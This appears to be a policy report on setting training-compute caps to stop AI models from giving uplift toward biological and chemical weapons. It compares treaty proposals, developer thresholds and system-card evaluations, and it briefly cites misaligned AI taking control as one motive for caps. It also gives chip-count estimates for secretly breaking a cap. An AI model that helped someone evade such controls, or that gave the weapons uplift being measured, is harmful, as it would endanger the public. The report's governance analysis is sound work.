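# Compute caps to prevent AI help with biological and chemical weapons

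## What a compute cap is and how weapons became a reason for one

A compute cap is a rule against training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed several since 2023, usually as the core of an international treaty. Most are meant to stop companies and states from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it.

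Biological and chemical weapons are a different reason for a compute cap. General-purpose AI models can answer questions about laboratory science, and a good enough model might help someone make a pathogen or toxic agent that they could not otherwise make. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other resources available. If only models trained with a very large amount of compute can give dangerous uplift, a low enough cap would keep developers from making more of them. Since 2025, developers have treated their leading models as at or past the point where they could help novices make such weapons. A cap meant to prevent this help therefore has to be at or below the amount of compute used to train current frontier models, the most capable in existence.

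### Training compute and why it stands in for capability

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which means 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24 FLOP.

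FLOP measures the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a developer would need roughly 5,300 of them to reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

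Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start training it. For the usual design of language model, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

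Regulators care about this number because of scaling laws. As compute rises, together with parameters and data, a model's loss falls smoothly. Loss is the error in the model's predictions, best measured on data it did not see in training. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, but not smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a decent guide to a model's general ability but a poorer guide to when it will acquire a particular skill, including the skills that a cap against weapons is meant to address.

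In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, explains why it would limit compute rather than the dangerous capability itself. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then containing it may be impossible. But a developer knows in advance how much compute it will use, and an inspector can check that figure from outside by monitoring the chips.

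People disagree about which compute a cap should count. After the first large training run (pre-training), developers improve a model with further training (post-training), which includes fine-tuning on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning used around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. They also thought it impractical to re-measure a model each time somebody adjusts it. The European Union's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. Yet post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. This matters more for a ban than for a reporting duty, because a developer facing a ban has a strong reason to move work into whatever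 the rule doesn't count.

### A cap and a reporting threshold

Major legislation has so far set compute thresholds rather than caps. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may still train a larger one.

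In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies developing models above it had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which people try to elicit harmful behaviour. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025.

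Heim and Koessler defend thresholds of this kind and would object to a cap. They regard compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use it as a first filter to pick out models for evaluation, then let the evaluations determine which restrictions apply. A cap will forbid some harmless models and permit some dangerous ones, and because it skips the evaluations, no later test corrects either mistake. The reply is MIRI's point about timing, that a model can be evaluated only once it exists. Which side is right depends a good deal on whether a developer can keep a finished model secure while others evaluate it.

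*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would set a compute threshold above which developers face compulsory audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could then halt development if the risks proved unacceptable.

### Published ceilings and their purposes

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four specify a compute cap. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) on MIRI's governance team. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025); *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors; and *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay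 by Aguirre (2025).

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Lighter duties begin at | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | No superintelligence until developers can build it safely |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | Prevent uncontrollably powerful AI |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | No superintelligence for 20 years |
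| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (reporting and licensing) | Prevent runaway development to superintelligence |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who list the threshold as a strict limit. Koopmanschap is a co-author of both papers. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, which sounds more like the European rule than a ban.

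The loosest of the four proposed caps is a thousand times higher than the strictest, although all four proposals are about AI that people could not control. Much of the difference comes from how the strictest and loosest proposals handle uncertainty. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and conclude that the cap should be low. Training a model at their cap of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. The cap is below the compute behind two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues also limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which covers some of what a limit on pre-training alone would miss. Aguirre starts with a cap of 10^27 FLOP as a backstop that regulators can adjust, and relies on legal liability and licensing to deal with dangerous systems below it.

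### How weapons entered the case

Weapons have been part of the discussion of compute caps since 2023. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, cites testimony by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI capable of enabling biological weapons was two to three years away. The US executive order of autumn 2023 prominently addressed models that make it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also set a second, far lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This is the clearest case of a government choosing a compute threshold with biology in mind, although crossing it triggered only a reporting requirement.

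AI companies set their own thresholds for similar risks. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, the common element in the companies' biological thresholds is significant help to people with limited scientific training, beyond what other resources already give them.

In the treaty proposals, weapons remain one concern among several. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly to prevent misaligned AI from taking control from humanity, and they think humanity could probably survive the other catastrophes, including novel biological weapons. They add that a halt would be effective against misuse, so people who do not share their main fear may still have reason to support it. Al Ramiah and colleagues list biological and chemical weapons alongside disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption. Aguirre says in a footnote that an AI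 system with expert knowledge of virology should probably face stricter scrutiny than its general abilities would call for.

A search found no proposal that rests a compute cap mainly on biological or chemical weapons, though one may exist. The case for such a cap therefore has to be assembled from arguments made for other purposes. *The Closing Window* (2026), a plan that builds on the agreement by Scher and colleagues, argues that not training a catastrophically dangerous model would take far fewer resources than controlling its use afterward. Once the model exists, somebody has to either monitor how people run it, for instance by detecting work on biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models.

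### The argument in four premises

The weapons-based case for a compute cap has four premises, which anyone setting or judging a cap can test one by one.

1. **At some level of capability, a model gives people dangerous uplift toward biological or chemical weapons.** The test begins with a choice of whose uplift to prevent, a novice's or a trained specialist's. The evidence is then what developers have reported about their own models and what trials with human participants have measured.
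2. **Models trained with less than some amount of compute lack that capability.** Testing this means turning the evidence into a number, working out how quickly the number has to fall as training gets cheaper, and looking for ways in which a model under the cap could gain the competence anyway.
3. **A cap can hold all developers below that amount.** Here the questions are what people can already download and run, which a cap on new training does not take back, and how many developers and training runs the rule would have to cover.
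4. **The harm avoided is greater than the cost.** To judge this, one has to compare the cap with narrower measures, such as removing hazardous material from training data or putting safeguards on models and physical materials, and then estimate what the world would give up.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false, and changing the cap to support one can weaken another. A lower cap makes it more likely that permitted models are harmless, but it also covers more developers, makes violations easier to hide and forbids more useful work.

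### Why the purpose changes the number

A compute cap against weapons probably has to be lower than one against superintelligence. MIRI hopes that the level it fears lies above the best existing models, and recommends staying below the frontier only because nobody knows how far above. In its judgement, the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense relevant to its agreement. It also mentions that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons. So frontier models may be below the dangerous level for superintelligence but above it for weapons. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, noted in 2025 that this was more than any system trained up to then had used. That suits a limit on something nobody has built. But in the same year, developers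 began to treat their leading models as potentially able to help novices with such weapons, so the capability that a weapons cap is meant to prevent had already arrived well below the limit. Aguirre, who wrote the chapter, concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent systems that pose acute risks unless it is quite low.

MIRI's agreement would let people keep using every model trained before it took effect, including those above 10^24 FLOP. This adds little risk if the concern is superintelligence, since none of those models is superintelligent, but it could leave models in use that are dangerous because they can help with weapons.

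A single general compute cap may not be enough, either, because small specialised models in biology or chemistry can carry risks and would fall below it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed very little compute compared with a frontier language model.

The reason for a cap also affects when it could be raised. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that to set a good condition for relaxing a limit, the signatories must agree on why they wanted it, whether to prevent engineered pandemics or for some other reason. A state worried mainly about pandemics might accept a higher limit once vaccines and disease surveillance had improved, while one worried about loss of control would want to wait for progress in making AI systems safe.

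A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because breaking it takes fewer chips. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, reaching 10^24 in about four months would take 100 chips, 10^25 would take 1,000, and 10^27 would take 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their large cooling plants. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Secretly breaking a 10^27 cap within four months would therefore require a site that is hard to hide, while a single container could hold enough chips to break a 10^24 cap.

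Koopmanschap and Barten have more confidence in tracking new chips, because only a handful of companies can make them, regardless of where the cap is set. Tracking new chips would not cover those already sold, and they estimate that on the order of a million of these are unaccounted for.

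## Choosing whose uplift the cap should prevent

Treaty drafters who want to cap training compute to prevent uplift first have to define uplift. A usable definition specifies who gets the help, whether the weapon is known or novel, what else that person could have used, and how much harm has to be possible. AI companies and legislators have already written several such definitions, though mostly to trigger safeguards or disclosure rather than to forbid training.

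### Definitions a drafter could borrow

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

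CB-2 covers novel weapons, and its footnotes define it fairly precisely. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model must replace a world-leading specialist, one of several hundred, whom the team would otherwise need to recruit. Uplift is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

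OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar pair of levels. A model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. "Novice" again means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the most serious category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it can, when connected to laboratory equipment, produce a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. In the second case, the attacker's own skill hardly matters. The whole framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

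Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources instead of their training. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has one "critical capability level" for uplift toward chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at a severe scale. The company's first framework, from 2024, had separate levels for amateurs working with known biological threats and experts working on novel ones.

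California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon among the catastrophic risks that large developers must address. "Expert-level" describes the help, not the person who gets it. The law excludes information available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is broader. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors and models that significantly increase the damage such actors could do. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers help with any chemical or biological weapon for people without technical expertise, and help with weapons of top severity for experts.

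| Threshold | Who gets the help | Weapon | Compared with | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known | Not stated in the definition | "Catastrophic", no figure |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Novel | Best AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic technical training | Known | Tools of 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
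| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or anyone if the model does the work itself | Novel, or a regulated agent if the model does the work | Not stated in the definition | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN level | Actors with low to medium resources | Either | Not stated in the definition | "Severe", no figure |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone | Either | Public sources other than AI models | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
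| EU code of practice | Any malicious actor | Either | Not stated in the definition | No figure |

The amounts of harm differ greatly. COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, according to an estimate that Anthropic quotes in its February 2026 risk report. That is more than 100,000 times California's figure of 50 deaths.

The cap also depends on the baseline used to measure uplift. OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2021, so a model counts as dangerous even if free models already give the same help. A baseline that included the latest free models would rise as they improved, and a treaty built on it would permit more capable models every year.

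A treaty should also spell out its own definition instead of pointing to a company's policy, because companies revise their policies. Anthropic (2026) records that it added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and rewrote its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. The rewrite lowered the damage a weapon must be capable of causing from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a similar scale. It also narrowed the help that counts from any significant help to an attacker to help that replaces scarce expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called this a reasonable primary scenario but worried about ignoring the others. For instance, making an already capable team much faster might not count. OpenAI's wording may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that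 the company was revising its framework after concluding that a forthcoming model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### The case for a novice criterion

The argument for preventing novice uplift is mostly about how many people are both willing and able to carry out an attack. Very few people want to commit mass murder, few could make a biological weapon, and hardly anyone is currently in both groups. If a model raised people with ordinary science degrees to the level of experts, it would increase that overlap more than it could by helping existing experts.

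A rough formula shows what the argument depends on. The risk that a model adds through some group of people is about

N × p × Δs × H

where N is the number of people in the group, p is the share who would attempt an attack, Δs is how much the model raises their chance of success, and H is the harm if they succeed. Suppose that one American in a million would make the attempt. Among 200,000 people with biology PhDs, that is 0.2 attackers. Among 20 million people with some technical education, it is 20. If Δs and H were the same for both groups, the novices would add 100 times as much risk.

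Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives another reason to worry about non-experts. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory equipment easier to get, so materials are less of an obstacle. Know-how is now a larger part of what stops amateurs, and a model can supply some of it. A good enough model can help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, which a website can't do.

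However, Δs and H are unlikely to be the same for both groups. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a mistake at any stage could end the project. If, to use invented figures, a model raised a novice's chance of success from zero to 1% and a specialist's from 10% to 30%, it would add 0.2 expected successes among the 20 novices and 0.04 among the specialists. The novices' figure is five times larger, but the increase in expected harm would be greater among the specialists if their weapons were more than five times as deadly.

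The calculation also wrongly assumes that intent and skill are independent. A determined group can recruit scientists or send its members to be trained. The large number of novices is a good reason to take their uplift seriously, but it does not prove that they are the greater danger.

### The case for an expert criterion

Some people would track uplift to experts rather than novices, and they argue that specialists benefit first. A specialist knows which question to ask, can recognise a wrong answer, and may be stuck on only one or two steps, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them, including the hands-on work. So by the time a trial shows novices succeeding with a model's help, similar models may have been useful to trained people for a year or more.

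OpenAI's ratings fit this order. Its original framework had a Medium level for models that help experts create known threats. OpenAI gave o1-preview that rating in September 2024 and first treated a model as High the following year. The 2025 framework has no Medium level.

Past attackers are the other main evidence. Members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology worked on weapons for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before trial, so no court tested the evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons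 development.

This history is weaker evidence than it looks. If only trained people could make such weapons before capable AI models existed, the successful attackers would have been trained people, no matter how many novices wanted to try. The record therefore doesn't show who would succeed if the weapons became easier to make. And the researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters already worked with anthrax, so a model would have added little to what he knew.

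Aum Shinrikyo had money, several years and scientifically trained members, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. People like these, who have training but with particular gaps, seem the most likely to gain from a model before novices do. But a model might not have closed Aum's gaps, since the group may have failed partly because it lacked practical skill or was poorly organised.

The recent blocking of scientists is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Some ordinary research will therefore look dangerous. The phrase "could support" does not establish what the scientists intended.

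The historical attackers were trained people using known agents, so they also don't fit either pair of company thresholds very well. CB-1 and High are about novices and known weapons, while CB-2 and Critical are mainly about experts and novel weapons. Since OpenAI dropped its Medium level, neither company has had a separate threshold for trained people using known agents.

Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These programmes employ specialists, so they fall under an expert criterion. But a government that secretly breaks its promises not to develop such weapons may well break a compute cap too. A treaty is more likely to work against private attackers, because nearly every government wants to stop them.

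### What each choice does to the ceiling

Developers already treat their leading models as able to help novices, so a cap meant to prevent that help would have to be below today's frontier. How far below depends on which earlier models were safe.

Under a criterion like CB-2, a cap near the compute of current models might be low enough. In August 2026, according to the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic began to act as though its models could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, but did not conclude that they could replace the scarce expertise needed for novel ones. A cap at that level would stop developers from scaling up further but still let them train another model of the same size.

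There may not be much room, though. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty, and said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

If the treaty instead aimed to prevent help to trained people with known weapons, the cap would probably have to be the lowest of all. OpenAI's ratings suggest it would fall below the level of some 2024 models. An "expert criterion" could therefore mean this one, which is stricter than the novice criterion, or CB-2, which is looser. People who call novice uplift a late signal are in effect arguing for a stricter cap than the novice criterion would give, so a drafter who adopted CB-2 in response would loosen the cap instead of tightening it.

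The novice criterion, with a margin below it, seems the best choice for a cap. Developers' assessments so far suggest that general-purpose models will be able to guide novices before they can replace world-leading specialists. If so, a cap that prevents novice uplift also prevents the kind of help described in CB-2. But a cap based on CB-2 alone would let developers keep training models that they already treat as able to help novices, and would leave safeguards to deal with the consequences. Because signals can come late, the cap should be some way below the level at which novices begin to succeed.

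Novice uplift is also easier to measure, because researchers can randomly divide people with little laboratory experience into comparable groups. Specialists differ so much in training that researchers would need either to recruit many of them or to compare each person's work with and without a model.

This reasoning does not apply to the small specialised models that a general cap misses, because such a model may help a specialist with a novel agent but be useless to a novice.

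Whichever criterion the treaty adopts, the cap also affects legitimate users. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes training models to give the public high-level insights that are useful to experts while withholding the detail a novice would need. A developer can make that distinction within a single model, whereas a cap prevents the model from existing and so takes its help away from everyone. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users when the aim is to stop experts. Anthropic warned that blocking all the relevant uses could seriously slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and was unsure whether the benefits would justify it.

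### Whether one ceiling can serve both kinds of weapon

Anthropic and OpenAI each use one set of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but both focus on biology. OpenAI prioritizes tests of biological capability and uses them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats can be more severe. Anthropic prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic.

Biological weapons differ from chemical ones mainly because some pathogens spread by themselves. A small release of a contagious agent can in principle harm people far from the original target, so the quantity an attacker starts with is a poor guide to the eventual damage. Chemical agents do not reproduce, so killing more people generally takes more of the agent. Anthropic therefore thinks that chemical attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would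 give the authorities chances to catch them.

Chemical weapons also depend more than biological weapons do on materials that governments can control. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare certain chemicals and the plants that handle them, and an international organisation inspects the sites, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A limit on AI models does less to prevent attacks that depend on hard-to-get materials. Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its analysis because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does, and the same reasoning applies to chemical weapons to a lesser degree.

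A model too weak to give useful help with biological weapons might still give it with chemical ones. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and killed people with it, while its biological attacks failed. One group's experience is thin evidence, but it suggests that, for people with some training, a known chemical weapon can be easier to make and use than a biological one. If so, a cap based on biological tests could permit models that are useful to a chemical attacker.

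How much this matters depends on the threshold of harm the treaty sets. The Tokyo attack killed more than a dozen people and sent thousands to hospital, most of them without grave injuries. A similar attack might just reach California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's, which is in the thousands. With a threshold like California's, chemical weapons could determine the cap and lower it further, to prevent attacks that controls on precursor chemicals address more directly. With a threshold in the thousands or above, biological weapons would usually determine the cap, and one cap could cover both. The higher threshold is more sensible for such a blunt measure, provided that somebody tests chemical capability separately, since a model's biology scores are only indirect evidence of its chemical capability.

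## What developers have reported about their own models

A cap meant to stop AI from helping novices make biological or chemical weapons has to be low enough to exclude the models that provide such help, so whoever sets the cap needs to know which models those are. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Since May 2025, the leading developers have repeatedly reported that their best models might help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. This is weaker than finding that the models would help.

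| Date | Model | Novice help with known weapons | Next level up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Experts rated no test conversation Critical |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models |
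| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (OpenAI) | Treated as High as a precaution | Below Critical |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Has CB-1 capabilities | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Treated as High as a precaution | Below Critical |

For the two Claude models of 2025, the next level up was substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and for the later models it is CB-2 or Critical. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025 as a precaution, and Google and xAI were similarly cautious that summer about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4.

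### Precautionary ratings in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 for models that could give novices the kind of help it now calls CB-1. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed that threshold, but its *System Card* (2025) says "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4". The company described the safeguards as precautionary and provisional. It did rule out this level of capability for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time with ordinary safeguards.

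Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests to show that a model is below a threshold: if the model does badly enough, it probably lacks the dangerous capability. "Rule-in" tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. They are harder to pass and much harder to run, because they usually involve trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests. Opus 4 did too well on them to be ruled out but had not passed a rule-in test, so the tests did not show which side of the threshold it was on.

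Anthropic said at the time that it had expected to face this decision soon, and that acting early let it develop and refine the new protections before it needed them. It also said it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI reached a similar position two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High label anyway because its previous models were already close to the threshold. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, and OpenAI worried that its models would cross the threshold without any single improvement looking important.

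Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours testing a version of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. They rated it about as highly as a specialist on tasks that mainly required knowledge. It did worse when it had to carry out tasks itself, and it gave some wrong details that could have wasted months of a semi-experienced attacker's work and thousands of dollars. The experts thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain the most. They thought undergraduates would still lack laboratory skills and critical judgement, but they worried about resourceful and persistent ones.

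News coverage sometimes presented a precautionary label as a finding. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent could "potentially" help novices, but then said the High label means the model can give them meaningful assistance. That is how OpenAI defines the threshold, but it had not concluded that the model met it.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

The most informative test from this period is an Anthropic trial with human participants. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards and with extended reasoning and research tools. Two outside companies supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps.

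The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each assisted group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 under the same rubric. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but close enough to the limit that Anthropic would not rule out the need for ASL-3.

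The ratio of 2.53 means that the plans earned about two and a half times as many marks. It does not measure how much more likely the participants were to make a weapon, or how much more likely an attack became. Every participant made at least one error that the graders counted as a critical failure, so probably none of the plans would have worked as written. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, do laboratory work or keep going for months after things went wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker test than the real task, and said it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift.

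The ratio is also imprecise. Anthropic reported the control group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. With the Opus 4 group's score held at 63%, the ratio would range from 1.7 to 5.3 across that interval. The low end is about Sonnet 4's ratio, and the high end is above the threshold for significant additional risk. A test with groups of this size can't distinguish between those possibilities very well.

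The trial also could not have reached the upper mark, a ratio of 5, which would have pointed to significant risk. The control group scored 25%, so even a group of people who all wrote perfect plans would have had a ratio of only 4. The trial could still have helped to rule the capability out.

The other tests of Opus 4 gave a mixed picture:

- On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted toward ruling the capability out and one above 80% counted toward ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, in each case with five attempts allowed.
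- On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat human experts on 17. The threshold was 27, and the two previous Claude models had each managed 18. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.
- Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

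Anthropic did not run its own chemical tests on Opus 4 and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The published case for treating the model as a possible chemical and biological danger was almost entirely about biology.

### The ratings in 2026

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026. It has three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this was the first release in which the company rated its smaller models High in any category. That may matter more for setting a cap than the flagship's rating, because it suggests that the capability OpenAI worries about no longer requires its largest model. But a model that is cheap to run may still have been expensive to train, and OpenAI could have used a larger model to help train the smaller ones.

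GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, but its biological and chemical rating stayed at High. OpenAI bases that rating mostly on four tests of laboratory knowledge, because it thinks one of the main obstacles for novices is learning to work in a laboratory, especially how to find out what has gone wrong. The results below come from the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

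| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% (counting refusals as correct) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

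Most of these thresholds are roughly the 80th-percentile expert score. The threshold for the tacit knowledge test is the score that the most common expert answers would get. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should, as a precaution, treat the model as High.

The result of three out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds. Astra passes the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. Passing takes 48 correct answers out of 60, and Astra gave 38, but its 16 refusals raise its score to 54. OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished procedures are saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to show much about further progress. It is considering dropping both.

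Models passed the remaining test, on virology, well before anyone treated them as dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored above the average human baseline on an earlier version. Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the expert average on the same kind of question, and Anthropic released it with ordinary safeguards. The test therefore does not show where the dangerous level begins. A treaty that relied on it alone would have to set the cap below the compute used to train models that their developers considered safe.

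Astra was also not clearly better at biology than Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both models for OpenAI. Astra set a record on SecureBio's virology test, scored about the same as Sol on a test about human pathogens, and did worse on a test of rare expertise, with 61.6% to Sol's 67.6%. SecureBio had concluded in July that Sol could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, a kind of trained user that neither High nor Critical describes very well.

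Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged it to be below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is close to CB-2, which also requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist.

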